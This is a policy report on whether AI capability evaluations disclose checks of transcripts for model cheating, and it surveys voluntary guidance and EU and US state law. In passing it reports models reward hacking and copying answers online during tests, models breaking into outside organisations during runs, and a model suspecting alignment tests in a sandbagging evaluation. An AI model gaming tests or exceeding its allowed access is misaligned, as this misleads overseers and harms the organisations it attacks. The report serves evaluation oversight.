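If the models hid nothing, a person or a scanner reading the transcripts soon after the runs could probably have spotted the problem. The difficulty then is getting someone to read them in time. Anthropic disclosed the four incidents between July 30 and September 9, but those dates don't show how long each problem went unnoticed. Judging how quickly transcript review works requires the date of each run, the date someone noticed the problem, and whether a transcript reader, a scanner, an alert or an outsider noticed it.

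In the summary of its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from very low to low, citing its increased uncertainty after the incidents were disclosed. It also reported that the new models matched or exceeded Mythos 5 on its cyber tests and had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released.

The incidents may also have affected the scores. If a test meant to be offline had internet access, models could have looked up solutions as well as attacked real systems. This applies to every run on the same set-up, including those that caused no trouble. An evaluator who discovers such a mistake should check the successful runs for copied answers and disclose whether any published score came from that set-up. Otherwise, a newer model tested without internet access could look weaker than it is when compared with an older model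 that accidentally had it.

After an incident of its own, which it calls the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI designed the test on which Sol went beyond its target 48% of the time. Eight weeks earlier, in the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI had reported that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in agentic coding tasks, but that the absolute rates were low. The two results are compatible because the later test used difficult or impossible tasks and removed the production safeguards. Dangerous capability tests also consist largely of difficult tasks, sometimes include impossible ones by accident, and often run without safeguards, so the higher figure is the better guide to how carefully an evaluator needs to check Sol's runs.

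Developers can still correct a result if they find a problem after publishing a system card. OpenAI updates its published cards and keeps a change log for GPT-6 Astra. In the September 22 entry, OpenAI (2026) noted that it had updated some alignment tests since releasing the model and added Astra's results on the new versions to an appendix. It could record a corrected capability score the same way, with the old score, the new one and the reason for the change.

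## What voluntary reporting standards ask for

Developers, evaluators, academics and government institutes have published voluntary guidance on how to report AI tests. An evaluator could follow most of it and still publish a dangerous capability result without saying whether anyone had checked the transcripts for cheating. The clearest exception is OpenAI's playbook of May 2026.

### OpenAI's list of validity checks

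OpenAI writes that evaluation reports "need to explain how evaluators checked for effects" that could undermine a result. The five effects it names are reward hacking, refusals, contamination, broken problems and sandbagging. A report that gave a score without mentioning reward hacking would not meet this standard.

Under the playbook, readers should learn how many test runs were spoiled by refusals. To check for contamination, OpenAI suggests testing whether a model can reproduce details of a task before it starts solving it. If reviewers disqualify successes for reward hacking, readers should also learn which ones, why, and how much the result depends on that judgement.

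That covers most of the fourth level of disclosure. The biggest gap is the error rate, because an evaluator could follow the playbook without estimating how much cheating the check missed. OpenAI also wants evaluators to "review samples" for every assessment, but in this field a sample can mean either a single test run or a selection of runs, so an evaluator who read 20 transcripts could reasonably claim to have complied.

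One of OpenAI's examples shows why such disclosures are useful. Apollo, an outside evaluator, led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might cause its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly, so it did not seem to be sandbagging. But in 52% of those runs, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, versus 0% in the comparison runs. Readers given only the score would have been reassured, without knowing that the model may have behaved well because it suspected a test.

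OpenAI wrote the playbook for third-party evaluators and doesn't promise to follow it in its own system cards. The GPT-5.6 card came out six weeks after the playbook and leaves out most of these explanations. OpenAI ran most of the tests in that card itself, and a model can exploit a developer's scoring program as easily as an outside evaluator's.

The wording also gets weaker towards the end of the playbook, where OpenAI lists what it thinks future standards for third-party evaluations should require. The list includes how assessors looked for reward hacking and "how confirmed cases affected scoring or interpretation", but all of it is "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". OpenAI doesn't say who decides whether a concern is serious enough to justify leaving something out, and it doesn't ask evaluators to tell readers when they have done so. If an evaluator left the integrity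 check out of its report on these grounds, readers couldn't tell whether anyone had done one.

The playbook covers cheating, refusals, sandbagging and weak test set-ups, so an evaluator who followed all of it would correct both scores that are too high and scores that are too low. A playbook that covered only cheating would deserve some suspicion, because a lower dangerous capability score could help OpenAI avoid expensive safeguards.

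OpenAI's control over access to reasoning traces is a bigger concern. The company provides them where evaluators need them to assess "deception, sandbagging, or evaluation awareness", a list that doesn't include reward hacking. METR and Apollo have had the traces since GPT-5, but an evaluator without them could still satisfy the playbook by describing a weaker check.

The playbook is a set of recommendations that OpenAI hopes will influence national and international standards. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline test of a model's capabilities through Codex, its own coding agent, but doesn't mention asking them to disclose their integrity checks.

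### Full marks without a transcript check

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set a much more exact standard for chemical and biological tests, with 28 criteria for how a developer should report them in a system card or similar document. A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting only the minimum, and nothing otherwise. They consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies all 28.

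None of the 28 criteria set out by McCaslin and colleagues concerns checking transcripts for cheating, so a developer could get full marks without looking for it. They grade only the quality of the reporting, so a report on a badly flawed test can pass if it gives outsiders enough information to spot the flaws. However, outsiders don't get enough information to spot successes that came from cheating.

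For agents, the criterion closest to covering cheating is about scoring. For full credit, the report must describe "task success criteria and how these were evaluated". If an agent had to rebuild a biological AI model from a published paper, the developer could satisfy this criterion by explaining how a program measured the rebuilt model's accuracy, without saying whether the agent had downloaded the original instead.

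Another criterion covers tests graded by a language model. The report must state whether anyone compared this grader with human experts or another automated grader and, for full credit, how closely they agreed. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample answer, three experts regrade 10% of the responses, and their grades correlate with the automated ones at about 0.8. But the automated grader receives only the question, the response and a reference answer. If the tested model had copied its response from a website, the grader and the experts would probably all mark it correct, so they would still agree closely.

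Transcripts do come up in the sample text for a criterion on how evaluators get the best performance out of a model. The sample text is an example of good reporting, not a requirement. In it, evaluators read transcripts for "spurious failures" and for problems with the environment, scoring, instructions and tools, mainly to find reasons why the score might be too low. They do this on a subset of questions before the main test, so the transcripts behind the published score might go unread.

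Other criteria would reveal some relevant facts. The report has to state whether the model had tools such as web search, so readers can tell whether it could have looked up answers. The report must also flag scoring details that could meaningfully affect the results, which probably include any runs the evaluator disqualified. The developer has to describe any notable uncertainties about interpreting the results, or say there were none. But a developer that never read a transcript would have no disqualified runs to report, and could truthfully say that no notable uncertainties had arisen.

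The omission is more serious because STREAM favours the mean and maximum scores. McCaslin and colleagues expect these to be the most informative in most cases, since a single dangerous answer could do significant harm. One illegitimate run can distort the maximum most. If cheating adds 20 points to one run out of ten, the mean rises by 2 points, but the maximum can rise by 20. In STREAM's sample text, a model averages 47.3% and reaches 68.8% in its best run, which the evaluator attributes to a change in the prompt. Someone had evidently looked into that run, but the criteria would have allowed the evaluator to report the 68.8% without explaining it.

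In an appendix on uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI, McCaslin and colleagues warn that participants may cheat by helping each other or using AI tools after hours. They recommend that evaluators report what they did to prevent this, and suggest documenting notable cases and how these may have affected the results. This is close to an integrity disclosure, and much of the advice would also work for cheating by models.

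The gap is easier to excuse in chemistry and biology, where many tests are written questions with few ways to cheat. McCaslin and colleagues say it would be "relatively straightforward" to extend STREAM to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. That is probably true of the existing criteria, but copying them unchanged would leave out checks for cheating, which are among the most important checks for agents. No extension or second version seems to have appeared.

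Staff of METR and SecureBio helped write STREAM, and 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies gave feedback. Reed and two co-authors (2025) used it to examine the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of that spring. Their review is evidence that reviewers find STREAM usable, but it doesn't show that any developer has agreed to follow it.

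### An item that evaluators can leave blank

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to naming the problem. It reviews 52 papers on evaluation practice and sets out a framework of what should accompany a published result. The framework places one group of items, "contamination, gaming & awareness", in the stage before a test runs, alongside pilots and scoring plans. This suggests that the group concerns precautions more than what reviewers find afterwards.

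Reuel and colleagues call their framework a "permissive reporting standard" and set no pass mark, so an evaluator can ignore the item without failing. Their software instead collects published results and shows readers what information is missing. It indicates whether a result comes with the settings needed to repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. None of these indicators would directly show that a model had cheated.

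Comparing scores from different evaluators could sometimes help detect cheating. If one evaluator gives a model internet access and another doesn't, copied answers might make their scores differ. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which more than one organisation had reported the same measurement, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold. But a different prompt or token limit could also explain such a gap, and most scores have nothing to compare with, since only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs.

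Their data also show how little people disclose when disclosure is voluntary. Of about 50,000 results, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and 95.6% lacked the maximum number of tokens. The evaluation plan and limits were missing from every agent test. On 180 pairings that both developers and third parties had reported, third parties supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and developers supplied none.

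Some of these gaps may come from limits on what the software can extract, and most of the benchmarks don't measure dangerous capabilities. Still, an evaluator who doesn't publish the token limit is unlikely to explain voluntarily how someone read the transcripts.

### Other meanings of "integrity"

Two sets of guidance use "integrity" to mean something other than checking transcripts. One is *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a checklist for reporting on audits, meaning formal evaluations of a model by an organisation. The questions under "integrity" cover how the organisation chose the evaluators, what conflicts of interest they had, and who paid them and on what terms. No question in the checklist concerns cheating by the model.

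Disclosing an evaluator's conflicts of interest would help readers decide whether to believe a bare assurance that someone checked the results. METR's disclosure that OpenAI had to approve its text is useful for this reason. But an evaluator with no conflicts of interest can still miss that a model copied a flag instead of solving the challenge.

Evaluation reports rarely cover even this kind of integrity. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on nine aspects, each from 0 to 2, and integrity had the lowest average, at 0.15. Only three reports gave any information about it, and most of that concerned the people who took the tests for comparison with the models. Eight of the 21 laws, policies and other governance frameworks that Staufer and colleagues examined called for disclosures of this kind.

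Their scoring method let a report earn full marks for review by stating that no review had taken place and justifying this, a feature worth copying. McCaslin and colleagues similarly give full credit to an evaluator who didn't validate an automated grader but explains why. Under a similar rule for transcripts, an evaluator who had read none could comply by saying so, and readers would at least know that nobody had checked the score.

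The "Guaranteeing Evaluation Integrity" section of SecureBio's published practices is about keeping test material secret, and the measures it describes don't involve reading transcripts. SecureBio withholds some tasks from everyone outside the organisation and regularly checks whether models perform differently on them than on its other tasks. It adds unique pieces of text called canary strings to its tests to make leaked copies easier to find. It doesn't give companies the solutions to its private tests, and it reports only overall scores, so that developers can't optimise their models for specific tasks.

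Withheld tasks can reveal some kinds of cheating but not others. Suppose a model can solve 40% of both the leaked and the withheld tasks without cheating. If it finds online answers to a third of the leaked tasks it can't solve, it scores 60% on the leaked tasks and 40% on the withheld ones, and the gap reveals the cheating. But if a flaw in the scoring program lets it pass a third of the tasks it can't solve in both sets, it scores 60% on both, and comparing the scores doesn't reveal the cheating.

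Small leaks are also hard to detect this way. With 100 shared tasks and 50 withheld ones, a difference of 10 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

Because SecureBio's tests are secret, readers depend more on SecureBio's own checks. Official solutions helped CAISI's reviewer models a great deal, and a developer without them would struggle to judge whether its model took a shortcut on SecureBio's tests. SecureBio has the solutions, so it could check for shortcuts and publish the number of illegitimate successes without revealing any task.

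SecureBio has adopted AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and its own practices expand on it. SecureBio is a member of the forum and helped develop the standard. According to SecureBio, AEF-1 covers access to the model, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparent methods and results, and sensitive information. For transparency, SecureBio promises "sufficient detail to allow the reader to appropriately interpret assessment results".

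SecureBio lists what it discloses: the tests, tools and settings, the results, the model versions and access period, and which tests are private. The list doesn't include a check for cheating, so a report that left one out would probably comply. A strict reader could still argue that nobody can properly interpret a score without knowing whether the model cheated.

SecureBio's other commitments would be useful if an evaluator found cheating. Developers can ask SecureBio to redact confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio says whether each redaction materially affects its conclusions, and it publishes corrections when it finds errors. These rules would protect a disclosure about cheating much better than OpenAI's general exception for confidentiality.

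### Government guidance

Government institutes have given detailed advice on catching cheating, but have been less clear than OpenAI about what evaluators should publish. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, released on January 30, 2026, CAISI invited comments on NIST AI 800-2, its draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. The draft's three main parts cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI says it aims to encourage practices that support "validity, transparency, and reproducibility".

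The announcement does not mention transcripts or cheating, although NIST had recently published CAISI's advice to share transcripts or review methods. CAISI did ask for comments on important practices missing from the draft. Researchers who study the reliability of AI agents responded in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

Adopting the guidance is voluntary, so leaving an integrity disclosure out of a report would have no official consequences, whatever the final wording. But CAISI wants good evaluation practice to inform decisions about buying AI systems, and a buyer could require an integrity check in a contract.

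The comment period closed on March 31. In July, other institutes were still citing the initial draft. They used it as a basis for *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the best-practice guide for third-party evaluators published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has ten members, including the UK, the US and the European Union.

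The network warns that models may "exploit implementation loopholes to score highly without genuinely solving the task". It recommends switching off internet access where a test doesn't need it, carefully isolating the test environment, and using language models to scan transcripts for cheating. Evaluators should compare the scanner's output with human labels on a representative sample and keep full logs, including those of any grading model, which would let someone recheck an old score. CAISI has separately called for evaluators to collaborate on practices and tools for this kind of review.

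An evaluator who followed the network's advice would carry out a fairly good integrity check but might never tell anyone about it. The network says evaluators who find a problem should "document" it, consider rerunning part of the test, and record any mitigations, all of which they could do in an internal file. The advice is stricter for evaluation awareness, where a model shows signs of recognising that it is being tested. If the model says so, evaluators should "report it alongside results" and discuss how it might affect the test's validity. The network gives no such instruction for cheating.

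It also tells evaluators to read transcripts, "particularly transcripts of failed runs or anomalous outputs". Failed runs can reveal refusals and broken tasks, but illegitimate successes are among the runs that passed. An evaluator with little time could follow this advice and skip every successful transcript that didn't look odd.

The network also says that evaluators should compare early results with scores from the developer or other publishers, and investigate large differences, to make sure that a model is running properly. If cheating has inflated the developer's score, this check could falsely reassure an evaluator whose test has the same loophole, because the two scores will be similar. An evaluator who has closed the loophole will get a lower score and may waste time looking for a fault in a sound test.

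The network suggests, as a starting point, that evaluators use 70% to 80% of a benchmark's tasks to refine the test set-up and keep the rest for the final score. This is a sensible way to avoid tailoring the set-up to the test, but it would also make each illegitimate success count for more. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, the published score would come from only 20 to 30 of them. With one attempt at each, a single illegitimate success would add 3 to 5 percentage points.

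The guide's most serious limitation is that it covers only multiple-choice and open-ended questions with automatic grading, and excludes tests of agents. Yet its specific examples of cheating all require a model that can use tools: searching for answers online, disabling failing tests and finding solution files in the test environment. The network says that its practices also apply to many agent tests, and refers readers to NIST AI 800-2, METR's example protocol and other work for the additional difficulties. Someone evaluating hacking agents can therefore use the advice on scanners, but could also reasonably say that the guide doesn't apply.

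Members of the network published companion pieces. One of them, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends stating a test's purpose and documenting its metrics, datasets and protocols. AISI describes the piece as a case for maximum transparency, with "selective disclosure" of sensitive material such as cyber datasets and methods of bypassing safeguards. The counts from an integrity check contain no such sensitive material.

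For each set of guidance, the table gives its status, its known adopters, and the wording that determines whether an evaluator or developer could leave out the integrity check.

| Guidance | Deciding wording | Could a report leave out the integrity check? | Status | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's playbook | Reports "need to explain" how evaluators checked for reward hacking and other problems | No, except on grounds of security or confidentiality | A developer's recommendations for third-party evaluators | OpenAI names no evaluator that has adopted it |
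| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | For agents, "task success criteria and how these were evaluated" | Yes | First version of a research proposal | Reviewers have applied it to three developers' reports |
| Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues | "Contamination, gaming & awareness", within a "permissive reporting standard" | Yes | Working research tool with no pass mark | The software covers results from 30 organisations, which did not have to sign up to the framework |
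| Audit Cards, by Staufer and colleagues | "Integrity" means selection of evaluators, conflicts of interest and pay | Yes | Academic proposal | The paper names no adopters |
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | "Sufficient detail" for readers to interpret the results | Probably | Voluntary standard from a group of evaluators | SecureBio |
| NIST AI 800-2, from CAISI | General aim of "validity, transparency, and reproducibility" in the announcement | Yes, because adoption is voluntary | Draft from January 2026, which other institutes still cited in July | The international network built on it |
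| Best practice from the international network | Use scanners to detect cheating and "document" any issues | Yes, and agent tests are out of scope | Voluntary guide from July 2026 | Ten members developed it, but the guide names no evaluators that follow it |

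## What the law requires in the European Union and the United States

Developers can ignore voluntary guidance, but the largest also face the EU's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. The EU rules come close to requiring an integrity check, although developers have to describe it only to the regulator. The state laws require developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but don't cover how to check the scores used in those assessments.

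The earlier worked example can test all four. A developer publishes a hacking score of 40%, from 80 successes in 200 runs. In 15 of those successes, the model looked up the answer online and nobody at the company noticed, so the real score is 32.5%.

### The European standard for a rigorous test

The AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, which could do large-scale harm in the EU. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models and to assess and reduce the risks. Most of the detail is in the European Commission's July 2025 *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Developers that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, though signing isn't conclusive proof. Developers that refuse to sign must still meet Article 55.

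Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They commit to "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations". Appendix 3.1 requires these evaluations to have "high scientific and technical rigour" and divides this rigour into three requirements. In the table, the definitions come from the Code and the last column is interpretation.

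| Requirement | The Code's definition | The example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | Results are "free from methodological shortcomings that could undermine the results" | Fails, because the test let the model find the answers |
| External validity | Results can serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment" | Probably fails, because most real targets have no published walkthrough |
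| Reproducibility | "The ability to obtain consistent model evaluation results" with the same data, code and conditions | May pass, because anyone who repeats the test with internet access could get the same inflated score |

The standard applies to the full assessment that a signatory carries out before release. Signatories also run "lighter-touch" tests during development. These don't have to meet the standard, but a developer could publish a score from one of them.

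Unless an exemption applies, a signatory must ensure that independent evaluators also test the model under the same appendix, so the standard covers their tests too. The signatory must not store or analyse the transcripts from those tests without the evaluators' express permission, so the evaluators may have to do the integrity check themselves. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests, but METR had ten for its work on Claude Opus 5.5.

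### Whether internal validity requires someone to read transcripts

The Code doesn't mention cheating or reward hacking by name, but its glossary gives examples of how a developer might demonstrate internal validity. These include large samples, tests of statistical significance, repeated runs under different conditions, keeping test data out of training, and "detailed inspection of trajectories and other outputs". The last of these comes close to describing an integrity check.

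The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) shows how a lawyer might decide whether that inspection is compulsory. The report covers only Commitment 8, on who in a company is responsible for managing risk. It interprets the commitment first by the ordinary meaning of its words, then by the surrounding text and related law, and then by its purpose.

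The ordinary meaning favours a compulsory check, at least for agents. Looked-up answers are a methodological shortcoming that undermines the result, and most of the other methods in the glossary wouldn't reveal them. A larger sample would only make the estimate of the inflated score more precise, and keeping test data out of training doesn't stop a model from finding an answer during the test. Repeated runs would help only if the evaluator happened to switch off internet access in some of them.

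The surrounding text supports the same reading. The Code defines "state of the art" as going "beyond best practice", and CAISI, AISI and METR already review transcripts for cheating. Signatories also accept that "purposive interpretation" is particularly important because AI is developing so quickly.

The Code's wording also provides good arguments against a compulsory check. The glossary introduces its list with "may be shown by, e.g.". Elsewhere the Code defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so the drafters could have used that word here if they wanted the list to be compulsory. In Appendix 3.4, their discussion of inspecting results mentions only software bugs and refusals that might cause "artificially lowered capability estimates". A developer could infer that the drafters were worried about scores that are too low.

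The first reading is stronger because the definition of internal validity describes a result the developer has to achieve, even though the methods are optional. The passage about lowered estimates doesn't narrow that definition, because it concerns the budget and support for evaluation teams. But even on this reading, the Code sets no minimum number of transcripts or minimum recall, so a developer with a weak scanner could still claim to comply.

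Inflated scores can also weaken the Code's safeguards. A signatory may skip outside evaluation and the public summary for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks. Suppose the old model is the one in the example, with a published score of 40% and a real score of 32.5%. A new model that scores 38% without cheating would meet this condition, even though it is better at hacking. The developer must allow a margin for measurement errors, but it can't choose a sensible margin if it doesn't know how much cheating inflated the old score.

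### What goes to the AI Office and what goes to the public

Signatories to the European Commission's Code send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report is normally due by the time they release the model, and they may redact it only where national security law requires it. Measure 7.3 of the Code requires "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". Signatories must also describe how they ran and scored the tests, what the tasks were, how they got the best performance out of the model, and how the scores compare with human baselines and across versions and settings.

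This list doesn't include the integrity check as a separate item. A developer that disqualified some runs would probably have to explain that as part of how it scored the test, but one that never looked for cheating would have nothing to explain, and the AI Office might not notice the omission.

The report to the AI Office must also contain "at least five, random samples of inputs and outputs" from each relevant test, "such as completions, generations, and/or trajectories". No US state requires developers to hand over such samples. But in the example, five transcripts drawn at random from all 200 runs would include at least one of the 15 lookups only about a third of the time. Raising that to 95% would take about 35 transcripts. Drawing the five from the 80 successes would double the chance to about two thirds, but the Code doesn't require that.

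The AI Office can ask for "a sufficiently large number" of further samples. Signatories must also supply any transcripts that "materially inform the understanding of a systemic risk". That would plausibly include the transcript of a model's only run that completed a whole network attack, like the run AISI and CAISI reported for Kimi K3. The requirement would be less useful for the lookups, because the developer doesn't know which of its 80 successes are suspicious.

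If the developer discovers the lookups after release, it may not have to correct the report. Measure 7.6 requires an update when something has "materially undermined" the justification for calling the risks acceptable, and a model that turns out to be worse at hacking than the report said doesn't undermine it. But the Code's examples of reasons to update include evidence that the risk assessment was "materially inaccurate". That would fit better, so the safest course is to correct the score.

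The public gets much less information. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summarised version of the Model Report "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make the safeguards less effective. The summary must include "high-level descriptions of the systemic risk assessment results" and of the safeguards. Stating that the model has moderate hacking ability might be enough, without giving the 40% figure or mentioning transcripts.

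The most convincing interpretation is that a signatory has to check for cheating in its tests of agents but can keep the details between itself and the AI Office. Someone could argue that publication is "necessary" because outside researchers can't assess a systemic risk without knowing how the developer checked its scores. This stretches the text, because a measure that requires only high-level descriptions of results is unlikely to require details of method. The Code's separate transparency chapter (reproduced in full in Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*) is no stricter, since signatories are only "encouraged" to consider publishing the documentation it covers.

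### Enforcement in Europe since August 2026

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can now request documents, get access to models for its own evaluations, require corrective measures, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission has also adopted a regulation on how it will carry out these evaluations and how long it has to issue and collect a fine.

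The Commission can fine developers for breaking the Act, but the Code is voluntary. To penalise the developer in the example, the Commission would have to argue that an unchecked score fell short of Article 55 and use the Code as evidence of what a proper evaluation involves. Article 101 also allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to formal requests for information. A developer that told the AI Office it had checked every transcript when it hadn't would be in much more trouble than one that had only missed some lookups.

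The European Commission describes private discussions with providers ("technical compliance dialogues") as a "first tool of choice". The Commission sent formal requests soon after its powers began. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first ones to August 24, but Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates them to September 1 and says that more than 30 companies received requests about safety, security and copyright.

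A Commission spokesman said on September 11 that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews story from October, describes requests more closely related to testing. The AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents in which their models broke into outside organisations, after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. It asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. If it does, the AI Office will probably want transcripts of the runs involved, which could also show whether models had looked up answers.

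The AI Office may not have enough people to read the samples in Model Reports. If all 18 of OpenAI's own capability tests in the GPT-5.6 card were relevant, the Model Report for that release would need at least 90 samples. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

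### What three American states make developers publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, became law in July 2026, but its most important duties begin in 2028. The three laws share most of their wording. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

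The main duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies that have annual revenues above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including how they set capability thresholds. For each new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card.

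The transparency report must include summaries of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which third parties were involved, and any other steps taken to fulfil the framework. Developers do not have to disclose anything else about their assessments, such as how a test worked or who read the transcripts. The California and Illinois laws, but not New York's, add that developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed industry best practice in these disclosures.

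The developer in the example could comply without even publishing the 40%, because a statement that the model stayed below the company's threshold is arguably a summary of a result. Illinois requires summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". That format would make scores easier to compare across many reports, but it would not show whether a model had copied an answer.

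These laws may not cover some dangerous capability results. All three define catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model evading control, or certain conduct "with no meaningful human oversight", such as a cyberattack. A test of autonomous hacking should therefore count, but a test of how well a model helps a human hacker might not. Automated AI research is not on the list, so it would count only as a way for a model to evade control.

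The laws apply to developers, so they don't stop METR, SecureBio and the government institutes from publishing unchecked scores. Developers send state officials regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but the states exempt these summaries from public records requests. So the public may never see the results for a model that a company decides not to release.

A developer's own framework could still make an integrity check compulsory. All three laws penalise a large developer that fails to comply with its framework. If a company writes that its staff will read the transcript of every successful hacking run before using the score, they have to do so. Developers must also describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices, so a voluntary standard could become binding. New York's wording is the strictest, because the framework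 must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic. But companies write these frameworks themselves, and the penalty gives them a reason to promise less.

### When a score becomes a misleading statement

All three states forbid developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The laws exempt a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". They don't define "materially", "misleading" or "reasonable", so applying these terms to the example requires interpretation.

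The 40% figure accurately reports what the scoring program counted, but it would mislead most readers, who would take it as a measure of hacking ability. The state would also have to show that the error was material, which would be easier if 40% and 32.5% led to different decisions about safeguards.

The developer would then rely on the exception, which requires both good faith and reasonableness. Good faith is easy to show if nobody noticed the lookups. Reasonableness depends on what the developer did to find them. If it ran a tested scanner and had people review the flagged runs, it has a good defence even though it missed 15 cases. Its defence would be weaker if it left internet access on and read no transcripts, because CAISI, OpenAI and the international network of institutes have all publicly told evaluators to look for cheating. Their guidance is voluntary, but it could still influence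 a court.

Suppose the company discovers the lookups a month later. None of the three laws explicitly requires companies to correct transparency reports, and the exception seems to depend on what was reasonable when the company made the statement. But if the company repeats the 40% as a comparison in its next system card, it makes a new statement while knowing that the score is wrong.

A ban on misleading statements can also discourage disclosure. A developer that doesn't mention its checks can hardly mislead anyone about them. Writing "we reviewed the transcripts and found no cheating" is risky if staff read only 20 of the 200, so a cautious lawyer might cut the sentence. It would be better to say that staff read 20 of the 200 transcripts, which is true and more useful to readers, but no state requires it.

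State officials would probably care more about errors that make a model look safer. If a developer wrongly threw out real successes as cheating and published only the lower score, it would understate the danger. The developer would also find it harder to plead good faith, because someone had decided to remove those runs. Disclosing how many successes it removed, and why, would inform readers and protect the developer.

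The state penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have the same limit for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, $1 million is 0.01% of revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%. In each state, only the attorney general can seek these penalties. Wilson Sonsini notes that the New York and Illinois laws expressly rule out private lawsuits, while California's does not and lets employees sue over retaliation. All three laws leave other legal duties in place, so a misleading safety claim could also lead to a case under securities or consumer protection law.

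### What Illinois auditors will have to examine

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require outside audits. A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The law firm Akerman compares the arrangement to securities regulation, where the state requires disclosure and leaves the public to judge. Akerman adds that California and New York don't yet have a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework.

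The Illinois General Assembly requires an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section". That section contains rules on transparency reports and misleading statements as well as frameworks. Some lawyers describe the audit more narrowly. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, for example, calls it an audit of the Act's "framework requirements", perhaps because the section is headed "Frontier AI framework". The text better supports an audit that covers all the section's rules.

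On the wider reading, an auditor would have to consider whether the published 40% was misleading. That would be a good reason to ask for transcripts, and the developer must provide "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. On the narrower reading, the auditor would check only whether the developer had followed its framework. If the framework doesn't mention transcripts, the auditor could approve the developer's compliance without reading any.

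Under either interpretation, the law doesn't require auditors to read transcripts or repeat tests. An auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. A procedure for checking scores before they reach decision-makers is plausibly one of those controls. The auditor must also describe its methods and the kind of information it reviewed. The developer has to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, so readers may find out whether the auditor looked at any transcripts.

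The next table applies each law to the example. The second column follows the texts closely, while the third is interpretation.

| Law | What the developer must provide | Would the lookups come to light? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through the Code | Full results and at least five random samples per test for the AI Office; a high-level summary for the public | Possibly, if the AI Office reads the samples or asks for more |
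| California's SB 53 | A public summary of the results | Unlikely without a whistleblower or an investigation |
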